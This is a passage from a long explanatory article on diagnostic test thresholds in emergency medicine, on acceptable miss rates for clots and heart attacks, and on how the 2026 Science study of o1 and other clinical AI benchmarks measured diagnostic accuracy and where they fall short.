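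The miss rate is a different percentage because it counts the same 16 patients as a share of the sick. In the whole study, 617 patients had a clot or died, so the miss rate would have been 16 out of 617, or 2.6%. Only the failure rate can be compared with a test threshold, because both are probabilities that a patient has the disease when the doctor stops looking.

PERC works only if the doctor already thinks a clot is unlikely. Among patients whose doctors put the probability above 40%, 31% had a clot. Meeting the criteria cuts the odds of a clot to about a sixth, which would still leave such a patient with a probability of about 7%, several times the threshold. The doctor's overall impression is therefore part of the rule, and Kline and colleagues suggest that each hospital try the combination of impression and criteria on its own patients before relying on it.

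In 2008 nobody had yet sent patients home on the strength of PERC, since every patient in the study had a test. *Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events* (2018) reports a randomized trial that did. Fourteen French emergency departments spent one period using PERC and another using their normal approach, in an order decided by chance. The trial included 1,916 patients whose doctors thought a clot unlikely:

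| | PERC | Normal approach |
|---|---|---|
| Embolism found at the first visit | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Embolism found in the next three months | 0.1% (one patient) | 0% |
| Had a CT scan of the lung arteries | 13% | 23% |

The normal approach found more emboli, though the difference may be due to chance. If it was real, most of the extra clots would have caused no detectable trouble within three months without treatment. A count of correct diagnoses would then favor the normal approach, even though patients in the PERC group did about as well with far fewer scans.

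### Heart attacks

The HEART score gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of its five items, and a total of 3 or less means low risk. The 58-year-old woman gets 1 point for her age and none for her normal ECG and troponin. If she has one risk factor, such as high blood pressure, and her physician finds her history moderately suspicious, she gets 2 more points, for a total of 3. If the physician finds the same history highly suspicious, she scores 4 and is no longer low-risk. In a borderline patient like her, the physician's judgment of the history can therefore determine whether she goes home.

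Studies of the score usually count major adverse cardiac events, which include death, heart attack and procedures to open or bypass a narrowed artery. Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021), in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, and *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* give these failure rates for patients with a low score:

| Patients | Failure rate |
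|---|---|
| Dutch study, one troponin test, events within six weeks | 1.7% |
| North American studies combined | 0.8% |
| Study of 8,474 patients, two troponin tests, only deaths and heart attacks within 30 days | 0.4% |
| Meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) | 1.6%, with individual studies from 0.9% to 5.9% |
| Cohort in *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* | 5.2% |

This range exists partly because researchers count different outcomes as events. In the cohort in the last row, 2.2% of the patients whom doctors sent home using their usual judgment had an event, or 0.5% if only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures count. Someone who goes home, sees a cardiologist as planned and then has a narrowed artery opened can count as a failure in one study but not in another. Weinstock and colleagues point out that such a patient may have received good care throughout.

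The other main tool is measuring troponin repeatedly. High-sensitivity tests detect much smaller amounts than older tests, so doctors can recognize a rise within an hour or two. They can usually rule out a heart attack if the first level is extremely low and the pain began several hours earlier, or if a low level barely changes between measurements. Patients whose results neither rule out a heart attack nor are clearly abnormal stay for more measurements.

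*From Haystack to Needle* (Schnittke, 2026), a set of teaching slides, describes a 70-year-old man with chest pain at rest who had passed a heart stress test six months earlier. His troponin was 24 at first, then 95, and later 1,115. The second measurement showed that something was wrong well before the level became very high.

The American College of Emergency Physicians' 2018 policy, *Emergency Department Patients With Suspected Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndromes*, supports early discharge for patients with a low risk score, a reassuring ECG and two negative high-sensitivity troponin tests two hours apart. It grades this advice C, the lowest of its three grades. According to *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, the HEART score and T-MACS, a rule based on high-sensitivity troponin, miss 0.7% to 1.7% of major cardiac events in most cases.

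Researchers who test a faster pathway must decide how many extra failures they will tolerate. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* describes a trial in which researchers expected 3% of patients sent home under standard care to have an event within 30 days. They would accept a rate up to 1.5 percentage points higher with troponin tests an hour apart. The French researchers who tested PERC also chose a margin of 1.5 points, although only one patient in their PERC group later had an embolism. If researchers tolerated no extra failures, they could never show that a faster pathway was safe, because no finite number of patients can rule out a very small difference.

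### How many missed heart attacks do doctors accept?

In its policy, ACEP assumes that most patients and doctors would accept a missed-diagnosis rate of 1% to 2% for major cardiac events within 30 days. Schnittke still quoted that assumption in April 2026. Alley and Mahler (2015) report that Kline and colleagues calculated the 2% figure from the test threshold, the point at which more testing would do at least as much harm as good.

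Many doctors want a much lower figure. Weinstock and colleagues surveyed 509 people at an emergency medicine conference in Las Vegas in 2018, shortly before ACEP published its policy. Of these, 47% would accept no more than one event per 1,000 patients sent home, including some who would accept only one per 10,000. Only 29% would accept 1% to 2%. The respondents chose to attend a conference and answer a survey, and they may have had different ideas of what counts as an event. But earlier surveys also found that most emergency physicians wanted a rate below 1%.

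The term "miss rate" causes confusion in this debate because people use it for two different measures. In a study from 1993 that doctors still cite, 19 of 10,689 patients went home with an undetected heart attack. They were 0.17% of all the patients in the study and 2% of those who had a heart attack. Both figures are correct, though Weinstock and colleagues calculate 0.17% and treat the usual 2% as a mistake. A doctor who takes "2%" to mean 2 in every 100 people sent home overestimates the danger more than tenfold.

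Doctors cannot achieve a rate of zero, as the illustrative test from earlier shows. A patient with a 5% probability of disease still has a probability of about 0.28% after one negative result and about 1 in 6,900 after a second, assuming the two tests err independently. Even two excellent tests would therefore not satisfy a doctor who insists on 1 in 10,000. The second test would also do more harm than good, because 0.28% is already far below the test threshold of 1.3%.

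Real tests are less accurate than this, and their errors are rarely independent. Even the scans doctors use to confirm or rule out a lung clot miss some cases. The protocol for the French PERC trial cites failure rates of up to 3% after a normal scan or angiogram.

Kline calculated the 2% figure before high-sensitivity troponin tests were common in the United States, so it should not be treated as permanent either. If a test becomes quicker and less burdensome, T falls, which lowers the probability at which testing is worthwhile. But high-sensitivity tests also detect small troponin rises from kidney disease and other causes, which increases the false-positive rate and raises the threshold. For a patient with a 1% probability, a second troponin test may well be worthwhile, but a hospital admission and an angiogram probably are not.

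### The harms of testing too much

The study by Kline and colleagues gives a sense of how much testing finds nothing. In 80% of the 8,138 patients, the doctor who ordered a test for an embolism thought another diagnosis more likely. That is not a mistake in itself, since a 5% probability can justify a test. But only 6.9% of the patients had a clot in the lungs or the deep veins, and the 4,127 CT scans showed:

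| Result of CT scan | Scans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 438 | 11% |
| Completely normal | 1,843 | 45% |
| Signs of another lung problem, such as pneumonia | 230 | 6% |
| Some other finding | 1,506 | 36% |
| Only a clot in a deep vein, or an unclear scan | 110 | 3% |

Each scan exposes the patient to radiation, which slightly increases the risk of cancer, especially in young patients. The injected dye can cause allergic reactions and may damage the kidneys. Of the 1,666 patients whom PERC and a doctor's impression would have cleared, 362 had a completely normal scan and so took these risks without benefit.

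Most of the "other" findings were of doubtful importance, such as enlarged lymph nodes or a little fluid around a lung. Doctors cannot always ignore them, so a patient who came in with a strained muscle may have to return for another scan and spend weeks worrying about cancer.

False positives are more dangerous, because they lead to treatment. If 1,000 people with a 1% probability of disease have the illustrative test, about 59 will test positive, and 49 or 50 of those won't have the disease. If the disease is a lung clot, each of them might take blood thinners for at least three months, which can cause serious bleeding. Some people with true positives may also gain nothing from treatment, if their clot is so small that the body would have cleared it.

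Doctors often admit patients with chest pain to the hospital as a precaution. Weinstock and colleagues list harms that can result from a hospital stay, such as clots, pneumonia, hip fractures from falls, and sudden confusion in the elderly. They cite an estimate that one in 164 hospital patients suffers a preventable harm that contributes to their death. That figure covers all inpatients, many of them far sicker than someone with a low HEART score, so the risk to such a person is probably lower. But even a tenth of that risk would be about 0.06%, more than half of the 0.1% that many doctors regard as the most they can accept.

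Over-testing also affects patients who are not tested. In the French trial, patients stayed in the emergency department 36 minutes less when doctors used PERC (margin of error 4 to 68 minutes). Across 100 patients, that would free 60 hours of bed time for others, some of whom may be having a heart attack. In *ACEP Clinical Policy*, Tomaszewski lists longer stays and excessive testing among the results of efforts to miss fewer heart attacks. An AI system that recommended one more scan per patient would also make others wait longer.

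### Where the model falls short

A threshold such as 1.4% is only a rough estimate. Lessler and colleagues found that five inputs affected their result most: the risk of serious bleeding from blood thinners, deaths from kidney failure caused by the dye, the risk of cancer from the scan, and the death rates of treated and untreated embolism. Good data on low-risk patients were scarce for all five. In the illustrative example, halving the benefit of treatment raises the test threshold from 1.3% to 2.6%, and doubling it lowers the threshold to about 0.7%. The difference between accepting 1% and 2% is therefore largely within the uncertainty in the inputs.

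A second difficulty is defining the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, show that the standard calculation counts some harms twice if the definition of the disease already includes the outcome that treatment should prevent. The definition of a "major adverse cardiac event" includes some outcomes of this kind, so using the rate of such events as p and counting the same events again in B gives the wrong threshold.

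Patients also weigh the same harms differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how bad a person considers the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. If a patient dreads tests and bleeding twice as much as the example assumes, C becomes 2 and T becomes 0.4, which raises the test threshold from 1.3% to 2.6%. Two people with a 2% probability of disease could then reasonably make opposite choices about testing. Weinstock and colleagues recommend shared decisions to make patients and clinicians more comfortable with care outside the hospital, and cite trials in which the method worked for patients with chest pain.

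Doctors' feelings about their own mistakes also have a large effect on their thresholds. Tsalatsanis and colleagues distinguish regret at failing to give a necessary treatment from regret at giving a harmful one, and the balance between them can raise or lower a doctor's threshold. In the tuberculosis studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, calculated treatment thresholds were around 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. They seemed to feel worse about a death from an unnecessary drug than about a death from an untreated infection. Emergency physicians who want to miss no more than one heart attack in 1,000 patients instead err toward testing too much, perhaps because a test feels less like an intervention than a course of drugs does.

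Fear of lawsuits also makes emergency physicians more likely to test. Missed heart attacks lead to more malpractice claims in the United States than any other condition, according to Weinstock and colleagues. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* says that doctors investigate patients they believe have no clot partly because of legal pressure, especially in the United States. A patient can sue over a missed clot much more easily than over a cancer that appears 20 years after a needless scan.

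In the model, if a doctor acts as though a missed case were ten times as bad as it is for the patient, B becomes 200 and the test threshold drops to 0.13%. That is close to the one in 1,000 (0.1%) that many of the doctors in Las Vegas chose. Weinstock and colleagues did not ask the doctors why they chose it, and some may sincerely believe that a missed heart attack is that much worse than all the harm an unnecessary admission can do.

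## What did the 2026 Science study of emergency cases measure?

The best-known test of AI on real emergency patients measured how often a model named the disease a patient turned out to have. It did not weigh missed diseases against needless tests. Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues published it in *Science* on April 30, 2026, as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. Five of its six experiments used written teaching and test cases. Most of the headlines were about the sixth, which used the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston.

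The emergency experiment tested o1, an OpenAI model released in December 2024 that works through a problem step by step before answering. The other five experiments used o1-preview, a version released three months earlier.

### How the emergency experiment worked

The fullest account of the method is in the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The researchers drew 80 patients at random from a two-week period. All of them had come to the emergency department and then gone to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. The published results cover 76 patients. For each one, the researchers took the text that staff had recorded at three points:

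| Point in care | Who wrote the text | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Triage nurse | Age, sex, complaint, vital signs, urgency level, how the patient arrived, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis |
| End of the emergency visit | Emergency physicians | History, examination, blood results, scan reports and the physicians' own reasoning |
| Admission | Doctors on the ward or in intensive care | A new history and examination, and these doctors' assessment and plan |

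Two attending internists (fully qualified specialists in the non-surgical care of adults) read the same text as o1 and an older model, GPT-4o. At each point, the doctors and the models wrote a differential diagnosis (a list of possible diagnoses), and only the first five entries counted.

Two other internists, Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis to use as the reference. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them.

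Doctors and models write differently, so the researchers converted every answer to a plain ranked list to hide its source. Software extracted the disease names, and a separate LLM spelled out the abbreviations. An emergency physician on the team compared 100 lists before and after the conversion and found one error. The graders also tried to guess the source of each list, and each grader answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time. The blinding therefore seems to have worked, which matters because Rodman is one of the study's senior authors.

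The graders used the Bond score, which Bond and colleagues devised in 2012 to compare older diagnostic software:

| Score | What the list contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | The exact diagnosis |
| 4 | Something very close to it |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped |
| 2 | Something related that probably would not have helped |
| 0 | Nothing close |

Brodeur and colleagues counted a 4 or a 5 as a success. The diagnosis's position on the list did not affect the score. In one of the study's other experiments, a patient had a skin infection caused by the bacterium *Erysipelothrix*. The model listed anthrax first and the right infection third, and it scored 5.

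### The results

The percentages below are the published ones, with the number of patients they represent:

| Exact or very close diagnosis among the first five | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| End of the emergency visit | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

Using the triage text alone, o1 succeeded with nine more patients than one doctor and 13 more than the other. With only 76 patients, the margin of error around o1's 67.1% success rate runs from about 56% to 77%.

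The grading was also somewhat uncertain. Before discussing their differences, the two graders agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did not know whose list they were reading, so their disagreements should not have favored either side. But another pair of graders could easily have moved a few patients across the line between 3 and 4, which would matter for a gap of nine patients.

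The study's main figure, 67.1%, is how often o1 included the correct diagnosis anywhere in its list of five. In a letter to *Science*, which he also published as *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Allen Li misread this figure as how often o1 listed the correct diagnosis first. Elsewhere in the letter, he correctly explains that the Bond score gives full credit for any position.

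The study also does not describe the 25 patients for whom o1 failed at triage. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield criticized this omission in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), a collection of scientists' comments for journalists. Xing wanted to know whether the errors were concentrated among elderly patients, people who don't speak English or people with unusual symptoms. An emergency physician would also want to know how many of the 25 had a condition that could have killed them that day.

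### The comparison doctors were internists

Kristen Panthagani, who criticized the national error estimates, is training in emergency medicine. The day after the study was published, she argued in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026) that it had not tested any emergency physicians. Emergency physicians have far more practice than internists at thinking of possible causes from very little information. She compared the result to an LLM beating a dermatologist on a neurosurgery exam.

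That comparison is a little unfair to the internists. All 76 patients went to medical wards or medical intensive care, where internists diagnose and treat similar patients every day. Internists are therefore a reasonable group to compare with a model at naming the final diagnosis, but comparing a model with them doesn't justify saying that AI beat emergency physicians.

It is hard to guess how emergency physicians would have scored. They are used to working with little information, which should help them. But, as Panthagani points out, they also favor dangerous conditions, and a limit of five diagnoses leaves less room for the likely ones. This would lower their scores, though probably by less than in an ordinary emergency population, because the patients in this study needed a hospital bed and so were more likely to have a serious disease.

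Two doctors are also too few to represent any specialty. At admission, the better one succeeded with seven more patients than the other, and o1 succeeded with only two more than the better one. With a different pair of internists, o1 could have had a much larger lead or none.

### The emergency team wrote the text

The model received text recording work that clinicians had already done. A nurse had decided which of the patient's remarks to write down, and physicians had decided which scans to order. As Panthagani says, the model did not decide whom to see first, ask questions, examine anyone or choose tests. If a physician notices that one leg is swollen and orders a scan of the lungs, much of the work of diagnosing a clot is done before anyone copies the text into a model.

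Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, raised a similar objection to the press release, which began by saying that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. He told the Science Media Centre that this was "too optimistic." The model had given second opinions on written notes and had not managed anyone's care.

The two internists worked from the same notes as o1, so the comparison is still fair. An AI giving a second opinion would also have to rely on other people's notes. Rodman told Harvard Magazine, in *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* (2026), that a system could run in the background and check patients' records for diagnostic errors before they happen. A test on real notes is much more relevant to that use than a test on textbook cases.

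However, a system of this kind is useful only if it catches what the treating team missed. The researchers did not grade the diagnoses of the emergency physicians who saw the patients. Some of o1's successes at the second point may have been diagnoses that the emergency physician had already written in the notes. The study's results do not include the most useful numbers for judging a second opinion, which are the share of patients in whom the team was wrong and o1 was right, and the share in whom the team was right and o1 would have misled them.

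Rodman told Narang in an interview in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026) that LLMs are very good at combining information that a physician has gathered. He said they are "not at all good" at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining a patient, hearing the hesitation in someone's voice and calling people who might know more.

### Patients who went home were not in the sample

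The 58-year-old woman with chest pain could not have been in this study because she went home, and neither could the man with the sudden headache. The study also excluded people who went from the emergency department to surgery or another specialist ward.

Choosing patients from medical wards makes grading more practical. Doctors there have time to investigate, so most patients eventually get a diagnosis that graders can use as a reference. Graders cannot use the Bond score to compare a list of possible diagnoses with a symptom such as "chest pain".

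But everyone in the sample needed a hospital bed, so the study cannot show whether o1 would recognize the patients who don't, which is the decision emergency physicians find hardest. A system that suggested a serious disease for every patient could do well on this sample and still cause many needless scans for patients with strained muscles or acid reflux. The sample also leaves out most of the patients whom the department sent home by mistake, and catching those mistakes would be one of the best uses for a second opinion.

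### Why the gap narrowed by admission

On the triage text, o1 led the better doctor by 12 percentage points. By admission its lead was under 3 points, which Li notes is not statistically significant. Brodeur told DHI in *AI vs. physicians* (2026) that the model's and the doctors' performance converged as more information became available.

The second doctor fits this description less well. Physician 2 trailed o1 by 17 points at triage, 20 at the end of the emergency visit and 12 at admission. The counts of patients show when each of them improved:

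| Additional patients with a correct or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From triage to the end of the emergency visit | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| From the end of the emergency visit to admission | 7 | 13 | 13 |

The emergency physicians' examination, blood tests and scans helped surprisingly little, while the admission notes helped both doctors much more. Panthagani suggests that the internists caught up because they had reached the stage of care that internists normally handle. Another likely reason is that the admission notes contain the ward doctors' assessment, which often states the diagnosis. Diagnosing a patient from those notes takes less insight than diagnosing one from a triage note, so a model's advantage would shrink even if it reasoned better throughout. Both explanations fit the published scores.

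A nurse or physician who thinks of a torn aorta in the first ten minutes may order a different scan and withhold drugs that hinder clotting. Li therefore goes too far in concluding that, because no clinical decision depends on the triage list alone, the lead at triage has little practical value. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that such systems could be useful when it is important to consider more possibilities. Early suggestions could help if they include the right dangerous conditions and don't raise too many false alarms, but an overall rate of correct diagnoses does not measure either.

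### The five experiments without emergency patients

The scores below for the other experiments come from the preprint, except for the management scores, which are the published ones:

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose conference cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 143 | Correct diagnosis on the list in 78%, in first place in 52% | No comparison |
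| Write up the reasoning in teaching cases | 20, in four stages each | Perfect score for 78 of 80 write-ups | Attending physicians: 28 of 80 |
| List must-not-miss diagnoses in teaching cases | 18 of the same 20 | Median share listed: 0.92 | No significant difference |
| Plan the care of patients | 5 | 89% of points | 34% without AI |
| Diagnose cases that nobody has made public | 6 | 97% of points | 74% without AI, a difference that is not statistically significant |
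| Estimate the probability of disease | 5 | Usually closer than the doctors | Usually too high |

The must-not-miss test is the most directly relevant to emergency physicians' work. It used simulated patients that the journal's publisher created for teaching. For 18 of these cases, an earlier study had listed the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, and three internists had checked the lists. The researchers gave o1-preview only the information from triage and counted how many of the listed diagnoses its answer included. In the median case its answer included 92% of them, but in a quarter of the cases it included 62% or fewer. The model did not do significantly better than attending physicians, doctors in training or GPT-4.

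A test with 18 cases could easily fail to detect a real difference. The measure records whether a dangerous condition appeared on a list, whether or not the patient had it, so it is not a miss rate. A doctor might leave a condition off because the triage information already made it very unlikely. Still, this was the only experiment that measured attention to dangerous conditions, and the one in which o1-preview's advantage over doctors was least clear. None of its cases came from the 76 emergency patients.

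### Do the scores reward long answers?

Li argues that several of the experiments favor whoever writes the most. The management test's marking scheme mostly adds points item by item and never deducts any, even for ordering a test the patient doesn't need. One question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food.

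Li gives the example of a conference case in which o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests in eight categories for a patient with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The tests included a bone marrow biopsy if the doctors found it necessary. The graders marked the plan "helpful", one step below full marks. In terms of the threshold model, they set the harm of testing, T, at zero.

This is a serious problem with the 89% score for management, but length probably does not explain all of it. GPT-4 also tends to write long answers, and it scored 42% on the same cases, far below o1-preview. The objection is much weaker for the emergency patients, because the researchers cut every list to five diagnoses. Even there, a doctor who listed only the two conditions worth acting on would have had fewer chances to score than a model that always listed five.

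Li also claims that o1-preview's lead disappears wherever the scoring rewards focused judgment, and cites the must-not-miss test and the six unpublished cases. Neither supports the claim very well. Counting must-not-miss diagnoses also rewards long lists, since extra entries don't lower the score. On the six unpublished cases, o1-preview scored 20 percentage points higher than doctors without AI, with a margin of error that ran from just below zero to 41 points. Six cases are too few to show whether the lead was large or absent.

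Li's complaint about the comparison doctors is partly right. In four of the six experiments, the doctors' scores came from earlier studies, mostly with different graders. Li also says the doctors worked on different cases from the model, but according to the preprint, they worked on the same ones in the management test, the teaching cases and the six unpublished cases. The change of graders might account for a few points, but hardly for a lead of 55 points.

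Doctors who used GPT-4 in the management test scored 41%, almost the same as GPT-4 alone. Xing suggested to the Science Media Centre that the doctors may have unconsciously deferred to it. The averages alone cannot show this, because the doctors could have scored 41% with answers quite different from GPT-4's.

### Probabilities before and after a test

In the probability experiment, o1-preview estimated how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Researchers in an earlier study had put the same questions to 553 clinicians and worked out reference ranges from the medical literature. Two of the cases gave very different results:

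| Median estimate | Reference range | o1-preview | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed heart arteries, before a stress test | 1–4.4% | 5% | 10% |
| After a positive result | 2–11% | 10.9% | 70% |
| After a negative result | 0.4–2.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Urinary tract infection, before a urine test | 0–1% | 15% | 20% |
| After a positive result | 0–8.3% | 90% | 80% |
| After a negative result | 0–0.1% | 1% | 5% |

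In the heart case, o1-preview's estimates would lead to better decisions than the clinicians'. Someone who believes a patient still has a 5% risk after a negative test will probably order more tests, even though the true risk may be low enough to stop testing. In the urine case, both the model and the clinicians were badly wrong. If the true probability of infection after a positive result is at most 8.3%, at least 11 of every 12 such patients are uninfected, and a doctor who trusted the 90% estimate would give all of them antibiotics.

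There were only five cases, all from primary care, but they show that a model can be excellent at naming diseases and still be unreliable at estimating how likely one is. The Bond score cannot measure this weakness, because a list of five diseases contains no probabilities.

### What the emergency experiment establishes

Earlier LLMs had done well on published cases, but skeptics had two good reasons to discount the results. An author had already tidied up each case, and the model might have read the solution during training. Memorization is probably a minor problem for the conference cases, since o1-preview scored 80% on those published before its training data ended and 74% on later ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Carneiro thought memorization unlikely but impossible to exclude completely. On the emergency patients, o1 did at least as well as two qualified internists. Neither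 tidying nor memorization convincingly explains that result, because the patients' notes were unedited and private.

Rodman similarly told Narang that the models' diagnostic performance held up with real clinical data and was not an artifact of tidy test cases, but that this did not mean installing one would improve anyone's care. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a project to build a rival medical model, called the evaluation "exemplary" in comments to the Science Media Centre, but said that AI was not ready to take over from emergency doctors. Newer models are better than o1, so the scores are more likely to understate than overstate what current systems can do with the same notes.

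In the preprint, the researchers called the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledged that emergency decisions are "often centered around triage, disposition, and immediate management and not diagnostic accuracy". *AI can reason like a physician—what comes next?* (Hopkins and Cornelisse, 2026), a commentary that *Science* published alongside the study, made the broader point that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor".

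### The headlines and the corrections

Many readers will have learned of the study from headlines that left out this distinction. Harvard Magazine announced that AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room tasks", and its article said the model had proved it could carry out real-world triage. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gave scores of 67% for the model and 55% "for physicians", but the 55% was one internist's score. Fortune (2026) said in its headline that AI had out-diagnosed physicians in the ER, although its article correctly described the two doctors as internists. Smithsonian Magazine was more careful. Its headline added that computers would not replace clinicians, and its article explained that the experiment had not affected any patient's care.

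Like the news coverage, the press release and the preprint exaggerated. The press release referred to emergency room decisions, and the preprint's title claimed "superhuman" performance. The researchers dropped that word from the title in *Science*, but they still wrote that LLMs had "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". Rodman told SAN, in *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* (2026), that he felt "a little bit queasy" about how people might use the results.

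After Panthagani's post, NPR and TechCrunch changed their headlines. NPR also issued a correction, and TechCrunch added some of her comments. She welcomed the changes but worried about readers who had seen only the original versions. Someone with a dangerous symptom might ask a chatbot instead of paying for an emergency visit. The study does not support that choice, because o1 worked from notes that a trained nurse or doctor had written after seeing the patient.

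## How can a more accurate system be a more dangerous one?

Suppose two AI systems each assess the same 1,000 patients with chest pain. Fifty of the patients have a dangerous condition and 950 have a harmless one. These numbers are invented:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous condition, identified | 30 | 48 |
| Dangerous condition, missed | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless cause, named correctly | 760 | 640 |
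| Harmless cause, but the system names a different harmless one | 140 | 60 |
| Harmless cause, but the system sends the patient for a needless work-up | 50 | 250 |
| Correct answers | 790 (79.0%) | 688 (68.8%) |

A benchmark would score A ten percentage points higher than B. But if doctors followed the systems' answers, A would leave 20 people with an untreated heart attack, lung clot or torn aorta, compared with two for B.

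B misses 18 fewer cases than A but causes 200 more needless work-ups. It therefore does less harm whenever one miss is worse than 200/18, or about 11, needless work-ups. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless work-up, A does 20 × 20 + 50 = 450 units of harm and B does 2 × 20 + 250 = 290. If a miss is only five times as bad, A does 150 units and B does 260, so A is better.

More caution is not always better. A system that sent all 1,000 patients for a work-up would miss nobody, but it would order 700 more needless work-ups than B to catch two more patients. That would be worthwhile only if one miss were worse than 350 needless work-ups.

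### Counting every error the same

System A ranks first on accuracy because accuracy gives every wrong answer the same weight. Mistaking a strained muscle for acid reflux lowers a system's score as much as missing a torn aorta. All 50 dangerous conditions together account for only five percentage points, so a system can easily make up for missing them by doing better on the harmless ones.

Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) found a similar reversal among real models in *IyawoBench v2.0*. They work for Iyawo Health, which runs a clinical AI platform in Nigeria, and tested LLMs on 200 artificial patients with fever. The models had to choose between treating each patient at the clinic, referring them to hospital that day and referring them immediately. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly for 68.0% of patients and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 63.0%. Both referred all 100 emergencies immediately. But of the 60 patients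 who needed to go to hospital that day, Llama kept 21 at the clinic and Claude kept four.

When the researchers penalized missed patients heavily, Claude did better than Llama, and referring everyone immediately did better than both. When they penalized unnecessary referrals heavily instead, a third model with only 46.0% accuracy came first. The test is small and its patients are artificial, so it is better evidence that rankings can change than that any of these models is safe.

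*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that LLMs naturally tend to make A's kind of mistake. Training teaches a model to continue text in the most probable way and then to give answers that people like. Neither goal reflects how much worse it is to miss an unlikely but deadly disease than to order an unnecessary scan. This worry is plausible, but developers can also instruct or train a model to be cautious, so each model needs to be tested for this tendency.

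### Judging an early decision by a later diagnosis

The *Science* study took its reference diagnoses from each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits. A diagnosis that doctors reach weeks later is usually the best account of what was wrong, but it is a poor guide to what someone should have done in the first hour, because the right decision depended on how likely each disease was at the time.

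A doctor who sees 100 patients, each with a 2% probability of a pulmonary embolism, should test all of them, because 2% is slightly above the test thresholds calculated for the disease. If two turn out to have a clot and the other 98 later get a different diagnosis, such as a strained muscle, a benchmark that accepts one answer per patient would mark "possible pulmonary embolism" wrong 98 times, even though all 100 decisions to test were correct.

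Scoring diagnoses in hindsight can also reward a lucky guess. Suppose a patient arrives with a fever and low blood pressure, and two days later a blood culture reveals an infected heart valve. A doctor who wrote "sepsis, source unknown" and gave antibiotics at once acted appropriately on the evidence available. A system that guessed "infected heart valve" on arrival, without evidence, would score higher.

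Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, measured how often a record contains diagnoses that nobody could have justified from the information available earlier. Their benchmark, published in July, covers 154,834 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital in the *Science* study. All of these visits ended in admission. The researchers used the diagnoses billed for the emergency visit instead of those from the end of the hospital stay, which already removes much of the hindsight. An LLM then compared each diagnosis with what the record contained at the moment of admission:

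| Evidence in the record at admission | Share of 242,729 diagnoses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 32.7% | Bleeding around the brain that shows on a CT scan |
| Only indirect | 37.0% | Thyroid cancer, known from the patient's history, in a man who has trouble swallowing |
| None | 30.4% | A condition that another hospital's scan had confirmed |

Only a third of the recorded diagnoses had direct support. The exact share is uncertain because sorting the diagnoses takes judgment. Four experts checked 1,000 of the visits, and at least three of them agreed with the LLM in 76% of cases.

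The treating doctors also knew things that the record mostly leaves out, such as how the patient looked and what they found on examination. Only 16% of the visits had blood results timed before admission. A diagnosis the text does not support may therefore have been well supported at the bedside. But a system that reads only the text cannot use that information, so scoring it against every recorded diagnosis rewards it for guessing.

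Even this benchmark gives models a little information that doctors would not yet have had. Li and colleagues included scans and blood tests from the time staff performed them, although doctors typically could not read a scan report until 1.8 hours later. When the researchers left out results that nobody could have read yet, their best model's score fell slightly.

### When "cause unknown" is the right answer

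The right answer for the 58-year-old woman with chest pain was that a heart attack had been ruled out and the cause was unknown. A benchmark would either mark that answer wrong or exclude her case.

Li and colleagues excluded such patients both by removing symptom diagnoses, along with administrative codes, and by including only admitted patients. In the American survey described earlier, 45% of the chest-pain patients who went home had only a symptom diagnosis.

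Removing these patients also makes a test look better than it is. The hypothetical test for acute coronary syndrome described earlier gave 45 true positives and 190 false ones among 1,000 patients, so 19% of its positive results were true. Suppose 400 of the 950 patients without the syndrome never get a specific diagnosis and the builder removes them. The same test now gives 45 true positives and 110 false ones, so 29% of its positive results are true.

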